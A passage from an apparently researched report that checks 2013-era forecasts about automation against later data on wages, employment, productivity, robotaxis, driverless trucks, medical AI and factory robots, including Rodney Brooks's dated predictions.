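| 1979–2013 | −1.8% | +11.2% | +37.3% |
| 2013–2019 | +13.8% | +9.6% | +11.3% |
| 2019–2025 | +15.0% | +6.6% | +7.4% |

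From the year the book came out to 2025, the median wage rose by about 17 percent, more than in the previous 34 years combined. The lowest-paid workers did best, with the wage at the 10th percentile rising by about 31 percent. Cowen gave no firm date, but on a horizon of ten or twelve years his forecast of stagnant or falling pay was wrong.

Wages at the bottom started to recover around 2015, as the job market strengthened and many states raised their minimum wages. They then jumped after the pandemic, when restaurants, warehouses and shops all tried to hire at the same time. *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), by Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, attributed much of the jump to competition between employers. It found that the jump also reduced the college wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over people without degrees. Dube's *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*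 estimated that wages at the 10th percentile rose about 15 percent between 2019 and 2024, more than in the previous 40 years.

Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* uses data through November 2025 and finds that low-paid workers have kept most of their wage gains relative to middle- and high-paid workers. Dube also adjusted for age, education and sex, because an older or better-educated workforce can raise measured wages even if no employer pays more for the same worker. The adjustment made the compression larger.

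In 2024, the median wage and the 10th percentile were both 29.0 percent above their 1979 levels, so the ratio between them was the same as in 1979. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles has closed much less. A worker at the 90th percentile earned about 3.5 times as much as one at the 10th in 1979, 4.7 times as much in 2019, and 4.4 times as much in 2025.

Dube and the Economic Policy Institute rely on the same government survey, so their agreement does not independently confirm the real gains. The figures also adjust everyone's pay with a single price index. If prices rose faster for the things poorer households buy, low-paid workers gained less than the table shows.

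The gains also stopped in 2025. The 10th-percentile wage fell by 0.3 percent, to $14.56 an hour, while the median rose by 0.8 percent, to $25.67. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute blamed the Trump administration's tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs. Average job growth fell from 168,000 a month in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025, and unemployment reached 4.4 percent in December, one percentage point above its April 2023 low. In *The K-shaped economy has come for your wages* (Rogelberg, 2025), Fortune reported that wage growth for lower-income workers was the weakest in a decade.

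By some measures the slowdown began earlier. The Richmond Fed found that the weekly earnings of the bottom tenth had been growing more slowly than median earnings since 2023. Weekly earnings depend on hours as well as hourly pay, which may explain part of the difference. Roh and Wilmers (2026) concluded in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures* that pay had risen in low-wage jobs while the structures that produce inequality had not changed. If so, the compression could fade in a long period of weak hiring.

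Cowen's forecast for the top of the wage distribution held up better. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the wages of the top 1 percent rose by 182 percent between 1979 and 2023, about three times as much as wages at the 90th percentile. But most of those 44 years came before his book, so the figure can't show whether the very rich pulled away faster afterwards. He also seems to have expected too few winners. Professional occupations, broadly defined, made up about 45 percent of employment by 2024, after gaining share for decades. These figures don't show whether the people who gained were those who worked best with machines, an idea that chess players were already testing in 2013.

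### Which part of the theory held up

The prediction that computers would keep replacing routine work was the most accurate. Clerical and sales jobs have kept losing share of employment since Autor, Levy and Murnane published their model of this process in 2003, and the decline in office work has sped up.

Autor's condition about tight labor markets has also held up, though few people noticed it at the time. Wages at the bottom rose in the late 1990s, stagnated in the weak job markets of the 2000s, rose again when employers were short of workers, and stalled when hiring slowed in 2025. The condition may have lasted because it is about supply and demand and requires no assumption about computers.

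Polarization forecasts were weakest on growth in low-paid jobs. In the task model, computers have little direct effect on cleaning or cooking, so employment in those jobs depended on household incomes, immigration, wages and how many people had no better option. Forecasters who treated polarization as a single technological trend missed that low-paid and high-paid jobs were growing for different reasons.

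The model's line between routine and nonroutine tasks is also moving. In 2014 Autor listed writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis among the tasks that people understand only tacitly. He discussed machine learning, which lets a computer infer rules that nobody can state, but found its results inconsistent and thought software might struggle to work out from pictures alone that a chair is for sitting on. He considered the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense "immense", but the obstacles to automating writing lasted about eight years. Computers still replace some tasks and help with others, as the model describes, but predicting which tasks they will replace requires a forecast of what they will be able to do, and Autor's was too cautious about work done with words.

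## Expert surveys and forecasts for the whole economy

The task model describes how the mix of jobs changes but implies little about the total number of jobs. In 2013 and 2014, several organizations made or collected forecasts for the whole economy. Some of these forecasts were for 2025, so we can now check them.

### Pew's canvass of experts

Pew Research Center ran the largest survey, *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), with Elon University between November 2013 and January 2014. Pew asked whether AI applications and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no.

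Pew called this a canvassing because it did not draw a random sample. It invited more than 12,000 people, including technology commentators, members of academic email lists and subscribers to its own mailing list. Fewer than one in six answered the jobs question. When asked for their main area of interest, 19 percent identified themselves as research scientists and a third chose "other". Pew said the result describes only the people who replied.

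The split also can't be read as a probability, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a person was. The result would have been close to 50–50 if all 1,896 people had thought the odds were about even, or if half had been certain of mass displacement and the other half certain that it would not happen.

The wording probably affected the answers too. Respondents first read that self-driving cars, digital agents and robots "are advancing rapidly". The survey had no "don't know" option, and John Markoff of the New York Times complained that it left out the answer he thought accurate, "too hard to predict".

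The word "displaced" was also ambiguous. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said he would answer yes if it meant getting rid of dull work, but he expected the number of jobs to stay the same and the working week to get shorter. Pew asked about the net effect, but its summary said the 48 percent expected machines to displace "significant numbers" of workers, which could happen without a net loss of jobs. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, blamed online shopping for the loss of sales jobs and called robots a distraction. Someone who agreed with him about the facts but counted a shopping website as automation could have given the opposite answer.

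The written answers are more informative than the vote. Vint Cerf of Google correctly expected that by 2025 people would hold conversations with computers and search the web through dialogue. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University thought people would be "surprised how limited" AI was, and Jari Arkko of Ericsson thought some of the technologies would take a long time to deploy at scale. Both doubted that machines would cause a net loss of jobs, so their votes counted the same, but only Arkko's reason held up.

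Even the optimists, 52 percent of Pew's respondents, expected faster change than occurred. According to Pew, they thought that by 2025 machines would have substantially taken over many existing jobs and people would have invented new ones.

### What the Chicago economists agreed on

In February 2014 the University of Chicago's business school put two statements to its IGM panel, a standing group of prominent academic economists. One was that "advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States". The other was that information technology and automation were "a central reason" for a decade of stagnant median wages. The Kent Clark Center's *Robots* lists every member's vote.

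| Statement | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation has not historically reduced employment | 34 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Technology is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 15 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

The near-unanimous vote on employment does not rebut Pew's 48 percent, because the panel was voting on a statement about the past. Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago commented that if automation had reduced employment over the last two centuries, "almost no one would be working anymore". An economist could believe that and still worry about 2025. In *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the Kent Clark Center later asked its European panel to vote on a forecast that robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially, "holding labor market institutions and job training fixed". Neither will stay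 fixed, so later unemployment figures cannot show whether the forecast was right.

The vote on wages depended heavily on how respondents read the word "central". Autor agreed with the statement, but added that trade was probably as important as technology and that the decline of unions also mattered. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley voted "uncertain" because he saw technology as one reason among others, though he and Autor may have had much the same view of the economy.

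The Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) reports that a year later, at a panel in February 2015, Autor and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers argued against a bolder version of the claim, which blamed the weak economy on a new machine age. The median wage recovered after 2013 as unemployment fell, even though computers kept improving. This supports their view, because it would be hard to explain if technology, rather than the long aftermath of the recession, had been the main thing holding pay down.

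### Employment and layoffs

Nobody can count all the jobs that machines create and destroy, so total employment is the best available test of Pew's question. It grew faster than the government projected in the decade to 2022. In October 2026, 163.6 million people were working, or 59.3 percent of the population aged 16 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That share was about half a percentage point higher than in early 2014, even though the population had aged. Varian was right about the number of jobs but wrong about the shorter week, since private-sector employees worked 34.4 hours a week on average, about the same as when he made his forecast.

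Unemployment was 4.4 percent in December 2025, when Pew's forecast horizon ended, and 4.0 percent in November 2026. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force. The labor force was a million smaller than a year earlier. Economists disagreed about whether this was bad news. One called the report "awesomely strong" because employers had so few idle people left to hire. In October the Bureau counted only 448,000 discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them.

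The forecast made by the 48 percent was wrong. Pew reported that many of them feared masses of people who were "effectively unemployable", and that did not happen by 2025. Machines could still have displaced more workers than they employed, with growth elsewhere making up the difference.

Companies now blame some layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend. On these two figures alone, AI has so far created more American jobs than it has destroyed, but many of the construction jobs will end when the data centers are built.

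The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and a company that replaces people with software may not mention it. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired, and payroll data suggest that firms have adjusted by hiring more slowly in jobs exposed to AI.

### One job in three

In October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, head of research at the consultancy Gartner, told a conference in Orlando that by 2025 one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines" (Barajas 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*, PBS). A month later, in Australia, he made a similar prediction about office work. Gartner (2014) quoted him as saying "Knowledge work will be automated" and listed financial analysis and medical diagnostics among the work that would be affected.

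Gartner soon softened the claim, clarifying that its predictions were more about a changing relationship between people and machines (Channel Daily News, 2014). In a release from the Orlando event, Gartner (2014) also forecast "a surge in new specialized jobs" over seven years, including integration specialists and regulatory analysts. Andrea Di Maio, another Gartner analyst, said that jobs would certainly be created but asked how many would be destroyed, according to Reason's *Robots To Steal One-In-Three Human Jobs by 2025*. Sondergaard's figure covers only jobs destroyed or changed, so it is not an estimate of the net effect.

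If "converted" meant that machines would replace the workers, the forecast was badly wrong. Losing a third of jobs in eleven years means losing about 3 percent a year, more than seven times the share that Handel's shrinking occupations had been losing.

Even if every displaced worker had found a new job, leaving total employment unchanged, productivity (output per hour of work) would still have jumped. If machines had taken over a third of the work and the displaced workers had moved into new jobs of average productivity, the country would have produced a third more per hour. Over eleven years, that is growth of about 2.6 percent a year from automation alone. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity in nonfarm businesses grew by 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since, from all causes.

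Sondergaard's figure of one job in three now looks cautious as a claim about what machines could do, since Anthropic estimates that they can already reach most job tasks. But he was forecasting how many jobs would be converted, and a forecast about the "relationship" between people and machines cannot be graded.

### McKinsey's trillions

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, picked out 12 technologies in 2013, including advanced robotics, genomics and energy storage. Its report *Disruptive technologies* estimated their potential economic impact at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year in 2025. World output in 2013 was somewhat under $80 trillion.

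The McKinsey Global Institute described its estimate as "neither predictive nor comprehensive", but in an article for general readers it dropped the caveat and wrote that the impact "will reach" $14–33 trillion by 2025. This helped turn an estimate of what was possible into a prediction, as also happened with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

Either version is nearly impossible to check, mainly because the total includes consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Suppose a driver would pay $100 a year for a map app that is free. The app adds $100 a year to impact as McKinsey measured it but nothing directly to gross domestic product (GDP), which counts things at the price people pay. If the driver also stops buying road atlases, GDP falls while the impact rises. McKinsey expected consumers to get much of the value in this way, and most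 of it for many technologies.

There is also no agreed baseline, because the impact in 2025 is measured against a 2025 without the technologies, which nobody can observe. Many products combine several of the 12 technologies. A warehouse robot that runs on a lithium-ion battery belongs to both robotics and energy storage, so a grader would have to decide how to split its value or risk counting it twice. The top of the range is more than twice the bottom, so even with an agreed method, widely different totals could count as success.

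The dollar forecast therefore can't be graded, but some of the smaller claims are much easier to grade. McKinsey thought that better batteries could make electric cars cost competitive within the decade, which can be checked by comparing prices. By 2025 that was broadly true in China but not in the United States.

### The productivity dispute

Productivity statistics leave out consumer surplus, but they are clearly defined, go back many years and are published on a schedule, so Gordon could disagree precisely with Brynjolfsson and McAfee about them. The growth rate matters because output per hour takes about 63 years to double at 1.1 percent a year, but about 32 years at 2.2 percent.

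*The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) summarized Gordon's argument that slow growth was not a passing effect of the business cycle. There was little growth before 1800, and he thought there might be little in the future. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected digital technology to speed up growth.

For most of the decade after Brynjolfsson and McAfee's first book, Gordon was right that productivity would grow slowly. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) acknowledged that productivity growth had averaged over 2.8 percent a year in the decade ending in 2005 and had since halved. They calculated that if the earlier pace had continued, the economy would have been about $4.2 trillion larger by the end of 2019. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, had already described the contrast between astonishing new technologies and disappointing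 productivity statistics.

They attributed the slow growth to a delay, which they later called the J-curve. When a technology with many uses arrives, companies have to retrain people and redesign their work around it. The hours this takes count as input immediately, but much of what it produces, such as new procedures and skills, doesn't count as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when the investment starts to bring results. The idea is plausible, but it makes the optimists' forecast hard to refute, because growth could be slow whether or not a revolution is coming.

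Brynjolfsson and Gordon avoided that problem by making a bet with a fixed end date. On the website Long Bets, Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity growth in private nonfarm businesses would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee (2026) noted Gordon's point that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. The Congressional Budget Office was also closer to Gordon's view, projecting 1.5 percent a year for 2021 to 2025 and 1.4 percent for 2026 to 2031, according to The National Interest's *Can America Bounce Back From the Pandemic With a New Roaring Twenties?*

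Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.2 percent a year, which is very nearly the period of the bet so far. Productivity rose by 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. With 6.75 of the ten years gone, and ignoring compounding, the growth he needs over the remaining 3.25 years is:

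(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) / 3.25 ≈ 1.0 percent a year

Even a return to the 1.1 percent of the 2010s would leave him narrowly in front.

Gordon's best chance of winning the bet may be a downward revision to the data. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (March 2025) put productivity growth in 2024 at 2.7 percent, half a point below the current figure. New data and revisions in March 2026 raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, according to the Department of Labor (2026). If the average went back to 2.0, Brynjolfsson would need about 1.4 percent a year from here to win.

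Growth could also slow down. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tested forecasts that assume the next five years of growth will match the last five, and they missed by an average of 0.86 percentage points. A shortfall of that size from 2.2 percent would leave growth at about 1.3 percent, still enough for Brynjolfsson to win, though some misses were surely larger. Fourteen forecasters gave him a 66 percent chance on a question at the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, but that figure is undated and looks low on the current numbers.

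A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth. Gordon conceded that the pandemic would probably raise productivity slightly by pushing companies to digitize and reorganize. The economist Daniel Rock, who thinks Brynjolfsson will win, told McAfee that the AI now affecting the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. In manufacturing, where robots are most common, productivity rose by only 0.4 percent over the latest year. The 2.2 percent growth of the 2020s so far is also a return to the average since 1947.

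Gordon's forecast of slow growth for decades was right about the 2010s and has been wrong about the 2020s so far, but the period it covers has not ended. The acceleration that Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected did not come in the 2010s. They were wrong if they meant it would come in the years just after their books, but partly right if they meant it would come eventually.

### Labor's share

The MIT pair's account of the recovery, with output and profits rising but workers missing out, has a closer match in another statistic. The labor share is the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits:

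labor share = hourly compensation / value of output per hour

Labor's share of output falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what people produce in an hour. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent in nonfarm businesses, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly compensation had risen by 1.0 percent after inflation, while productivity had risen by 2.1 percent.

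One would expect the labor share to fall if machines were doing more of the work, but it would also fall if companies had more power to set prices or hold down pay. In 2013 the weak job market was a simpler explanation, since it left workers with little bargaining power. That explanation is much weaker now that the share has reached a record low with unemployment close to 4 percent.

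## Forecasts based on a single machine or product

Gordon and Brynjolfsson bet on one statistic for the whole economy, but other forecasters of the period reasoned from one machine. They saw a car drive itself or a computer win a quiz show, and estimated how soon such machines would be doing the same work everywhere. A demonstration proves that a machine can do something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. It is a much poorer guide to how long a company will need to offer the same thing to the public every day, at a price customers will pay.

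### Driverless cars

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows when turning left across traffic. The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert without a driver, and the best entrant got stuck after seven miles. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and a car from Thrun's Stanford team came first. Two years later six vehicles finished a course through mock city traffic on a closed air base. By the time Google made its self-driving car project public in 2010, its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles, with a person at the wheel who occasionally took over.

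Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for driving. Engineers instead used software that learned from examples to recognize cars and cyclists, along with laser sensors and detailed maps that human drivers don't have. Computers were driving cars by 2010 with a person at the wheel, and by 2020 without one. Levy and Murnane had mistakenly treated the way computers worked in 2004 as a limit on what computers could do.

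In September 2012 California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law on driverless cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at the ceremony that one could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this", which meant by September 2017. By then Google's project had become a separate company, Waymo, and a few hundred selected people near Phoenix were taking rides with a Waymo employee in the driver's seat. Brin's forecast was partly right, as Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the general public there in October 2020, about three years late.

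Carmakers made bolder promises and delivered less. Nissan announced in August 2013 that it would have several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020, and Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in 2021. Neither company kept its promise. The closest product Nissan sold by 2020 was a system that steers on Japanese highways while the driver watches the road. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

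Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major city, San Francisco, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's yearly review of his own technology forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). GM suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and closed it in December 2024.

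### Robotaxis and driverless trucks in 2026

*Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. In September it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and by the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities. The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15 percent of ride bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in the Russian article *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. In China, the other large market, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

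Even Waymo has trouble forecasting its own growth. In February 2026 its co-chief executive said that the company was "on track to serve over one million rides per week" by the end of the year (Waymo 2026). On November 4 the research firm Sacra (2026) still put the figure at just over 500,000, from about 4,000 vehicles. That number is rounded and could be out of date, but California's regulator publishes exact counts. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) reported 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record, but only about 8 percent above the weekly peak in April. Waymo will almost certainly miss its target, which it set less than a year ahead.

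Trucks are much further behind. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that computers would "soon" automate truck driving. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company launched the first driverless commercial trucking on American public roads only in 2025. It had five trucks running that autumn, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

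Aurora's vehicles had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so one driver would take about four or five years to cover that distance. If "soon" meant ten years, Frey and Osborne were wrong about trucks. Truck-driver employment grew over the decade to 2018.

The next two years may be different. Aurora (2026) announced in July that it was ready to put "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year". FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gives a target production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by December. The carrier Hirschbach plans to take 500 in 2027 and 2028, but under a memorandum of understanding, which is usually weaker than an order. Paxton is fairly hopeful about Aurora but notes that self-driving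 trucks have seemed about to take off for a very long time.

### Watson and the claim about doctors

Within days of Watson's *Jeopardy!* win in February 2011, IBM announced a medical partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. It roughly kept to that schedule. In February 2013 IBM, the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center presented products to help doctors choose lung cancer treatments and insurers approve them.

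The problem was the products' capabilities. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short correct answer, usually somewhere in the text that Watson had stored, and players learn at once whether they are right. A cancer patient's record is full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. Good doctors may disagree about the treatment, and it takes months or years to learn whether the choice was good.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in October 2013 that it was using Watson in its campaign to end cancer. University of Texas auditors later found that the center had spent about $62 million on the project without using the system to treat patients. MD Anderson had meanwhile changed its electronic record software, and the Watson tool did not work with the new system. IBM's support ended in 2016, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm. IBM correctly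 forecast the launch date, but it was wrong that the quiz-winning machine would change cancer care.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made a broader claim in a December 2012 Fortune column headlined "Technology will replace 80% of what doctors do". The headline gave no date for this change. According to press reports, he had predicted in a talk that summer that machines would replace 80 percent of doctors, which is a much bolder claim.

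After ten years, Khosla's claim had proved wrong about adoption. In 2022 doctors were still taking histories, examining patients, ordering tests and choosing treatments, and there were more of them than in 2012. The claim looks much more accurate about what machines can do. In a 2025 Microsoft study, an AI system solved about 85 percent of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while experienced doctors, working without reference books or search engines, solved 20 percent. These were written puzzles with known answers, more like *Jeopardy!* questions than clinic visits. But in a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without one.

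Most diagnostic AI in routine use performs a narrow task. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, most of which help to read medical images. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that most needed one radiologist instead of two. This cut the screen-reading work by 44 percent, and the radiologists found slightly more cancers. Very few devices reach a diagnosis alone. The first, which the agency authorized in 2018, checks only for eye damage in people with diabetes.

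### Factory robots and delivery drones

In the summer of 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, announced that the company would go from 10,000 robots to a million within three years. The whole world then had about 1.2 million industrial robots. Gou was extrapolating from Foxconn's existing machines, which could spray, weld and do simple assembly. By late 2016 the company had installed about 40,000, or 4 percent of the target. China as a whole did not reach a million until about 2021. Phones are hard to assemble with robots because they contain many small, flexible parts and their design changes every year. A line of robots could need rebuilding before it had paid for itself, while people could learn the new model in days.

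In September 2012, Brooks's company Rethink Robotics launched Baxter, a two-armed robot that cost about $22,000. It could work next to people without a cage, and a worker could teach it a task by moving its arms. Brynjolfsson and McAfee featured it prominently in *The Second Machine Age*. By Brooks's account, Rethink delivered thousands of Baxters and of a later model, Sawyer, to factories between 2012 and 2018. The company then closed. The springs that made Baxter safe also made it slow and imprecise, which ruled out many of the jobs that factories wanted done.

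Some of the robots stayed in use for years. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours, equal to about 17 years of forty-hour weeks, when its owner shut it down in late 2025. The Danish company Universal Robots sold far more arms of the same type. People who expected small, cheap robots to work beside factory staff were right, but they picked the wrong robot in Baxter.

Jeff Bezos of Amazon showed a delivery drone on the television program *60 Minutes* in December 2013 and said he thought customers might be able to use it in four or five years. The forecast was wrong. Amazon made its first drone deliveries to American customers nine years later, in December 2022, in two small places in California and Texas. Until 2024 it generally had to post observers to keep the drones in sight, and in 2025 it served parts of a handful of metropolitan areas. Drones spread faster where existing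 delivery was worse. Zipline, an American company that began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, passed a million deliveries in 2024.

### From a demonstration to a service

Driving is mostly easy, and a demonstration mostly samples the easy part. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

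miles needed = −ln(0.05) / death rate ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026, about 2,000 times Google's 140,000 miles in 2010. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is Waymo's own analysis, but injuries are far more common than deaths, so the mileage is large enough to support a comparison.

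Many rare situations can also occur at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked intersections. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and it began returning them only at the end of July.

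The remote workers are also a cost that passengers don't see. In the third quarter of 2026 they helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which taxi drivers do without anyone counting it as work. Cars without passengers still use electricity and wear out tires, and 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider.

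Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of some smaller businesses. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. The loss shows how much money a company may need to get from proving that a car can drive itself to making a profit. Much of it is presumably the cost of expanding, so it doesn't indicate what a ride will cost once the service is mature.

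American carriers spend roughly a dollar a mile on a truck driver's pay and benefits. Aurora aims to charge them at least 85 cents a mile for its self-driving software, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). That would save carriers at most about 15 cents a mile, although a truck without a driver can also run through the night. Aurora expects its second generation of hardware to cost less than half as much as the first. In the second quarter of 2026 it lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million.

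Someone also has to pay when a machine makes a mistake. Aurora, which for now mostly runs the trucks itself, carries the insurance. The company behind the diabetic eye test took out malpractice insurance for its product. IBM avoided the problem by selling Watson's output as advice, with a doctor responsible for every decision. But the doctor still had to read the whole case, so Watson saved little of the time that was supposed to justify its price.

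Carmakers, Foxconn and Amazon controlled their own machines and still missed their forecast dates by years, so lack of information can't fully explain the errors. They also stood to gain from announcing early dates, which attract investors, engineers and free publicity. Brooks's less cynical explanation is that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic effects move at different speeds, and people assume the speed of one applies to the others.

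### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published a long list of predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to grade it every year until 2050. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he was reacting to hype, including the idea that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of his dates are given as "no earlier than". The table lists some that are relevant to the forecasts above.

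| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | Not before 2021 or 2022 | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo reached about 10 in early 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote helpers |
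| A chatbot in public use that keeps track of a long conversation | 2025 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| A robot that carries a package from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | No such service |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No such product |

The first row has two dates because the list in Brooks (2019) has 2022 and his latest list has 2021.

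Brooks's timing for large-scale adoption has been very good. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared his 50-city forecast safe a year and a half early. Waymo has passed the ten cities he expected it to reach in 2026, but opening in all 15 American cities it lists as next would bring it to only 30. He was also right that robots would not soon carry packages indoors or help people out of bed, though makers of humanoid robots were promising far more.

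Many of his forecasts are easy to get right, though, because they give only an earliest date. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster who doubted everything would score well. His record is mixed on the smaller number of forecasts that give a latest date, which are harder to get right. He correctly predicted that a private company would fly people to the edge of space by the end of 2018. But he also expected paying customers to be making such trips more than once a week by 2026, and he now concedes that this was too optimistic. He expected some major city to close an area to human drivers by 2031, and now thinks that forecast is "in grave danger".

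Brooks was clearly too pessimistic about when driverless taxis would let passengers choose their pick-up point. He forecast 2032 at the earliest, but since June 2024 anyone in San Francisco has been able to order a Waymo to and from most addresses, though passengers sometimes have a short walk. Brooks does not count this because, as he said as early as 2019, he meant cars that need no human help, even from a distance. In 2026, however, he relaxed that condition for his 50-city forecast, on the grounds that the world had changed. The 50-city forecast was right with or without the change, but under the relaxed condition the 2032 forecast has already failed.

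Brooks graded another of his predictions too generously. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling it. They appeared within that period, but they are a form of deep learning, as he explains in his own 2026 scorecard.

Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976, made his worst forecast after the list. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings, most of it for AI, more than twice as much as a year earlier. His best forecasts were about machines that somebody has to build, insure, install and repair one at a time, whereas a chatbot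 can reach a new user through a phone the user already owns.

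## Chess as a model for people working with machines

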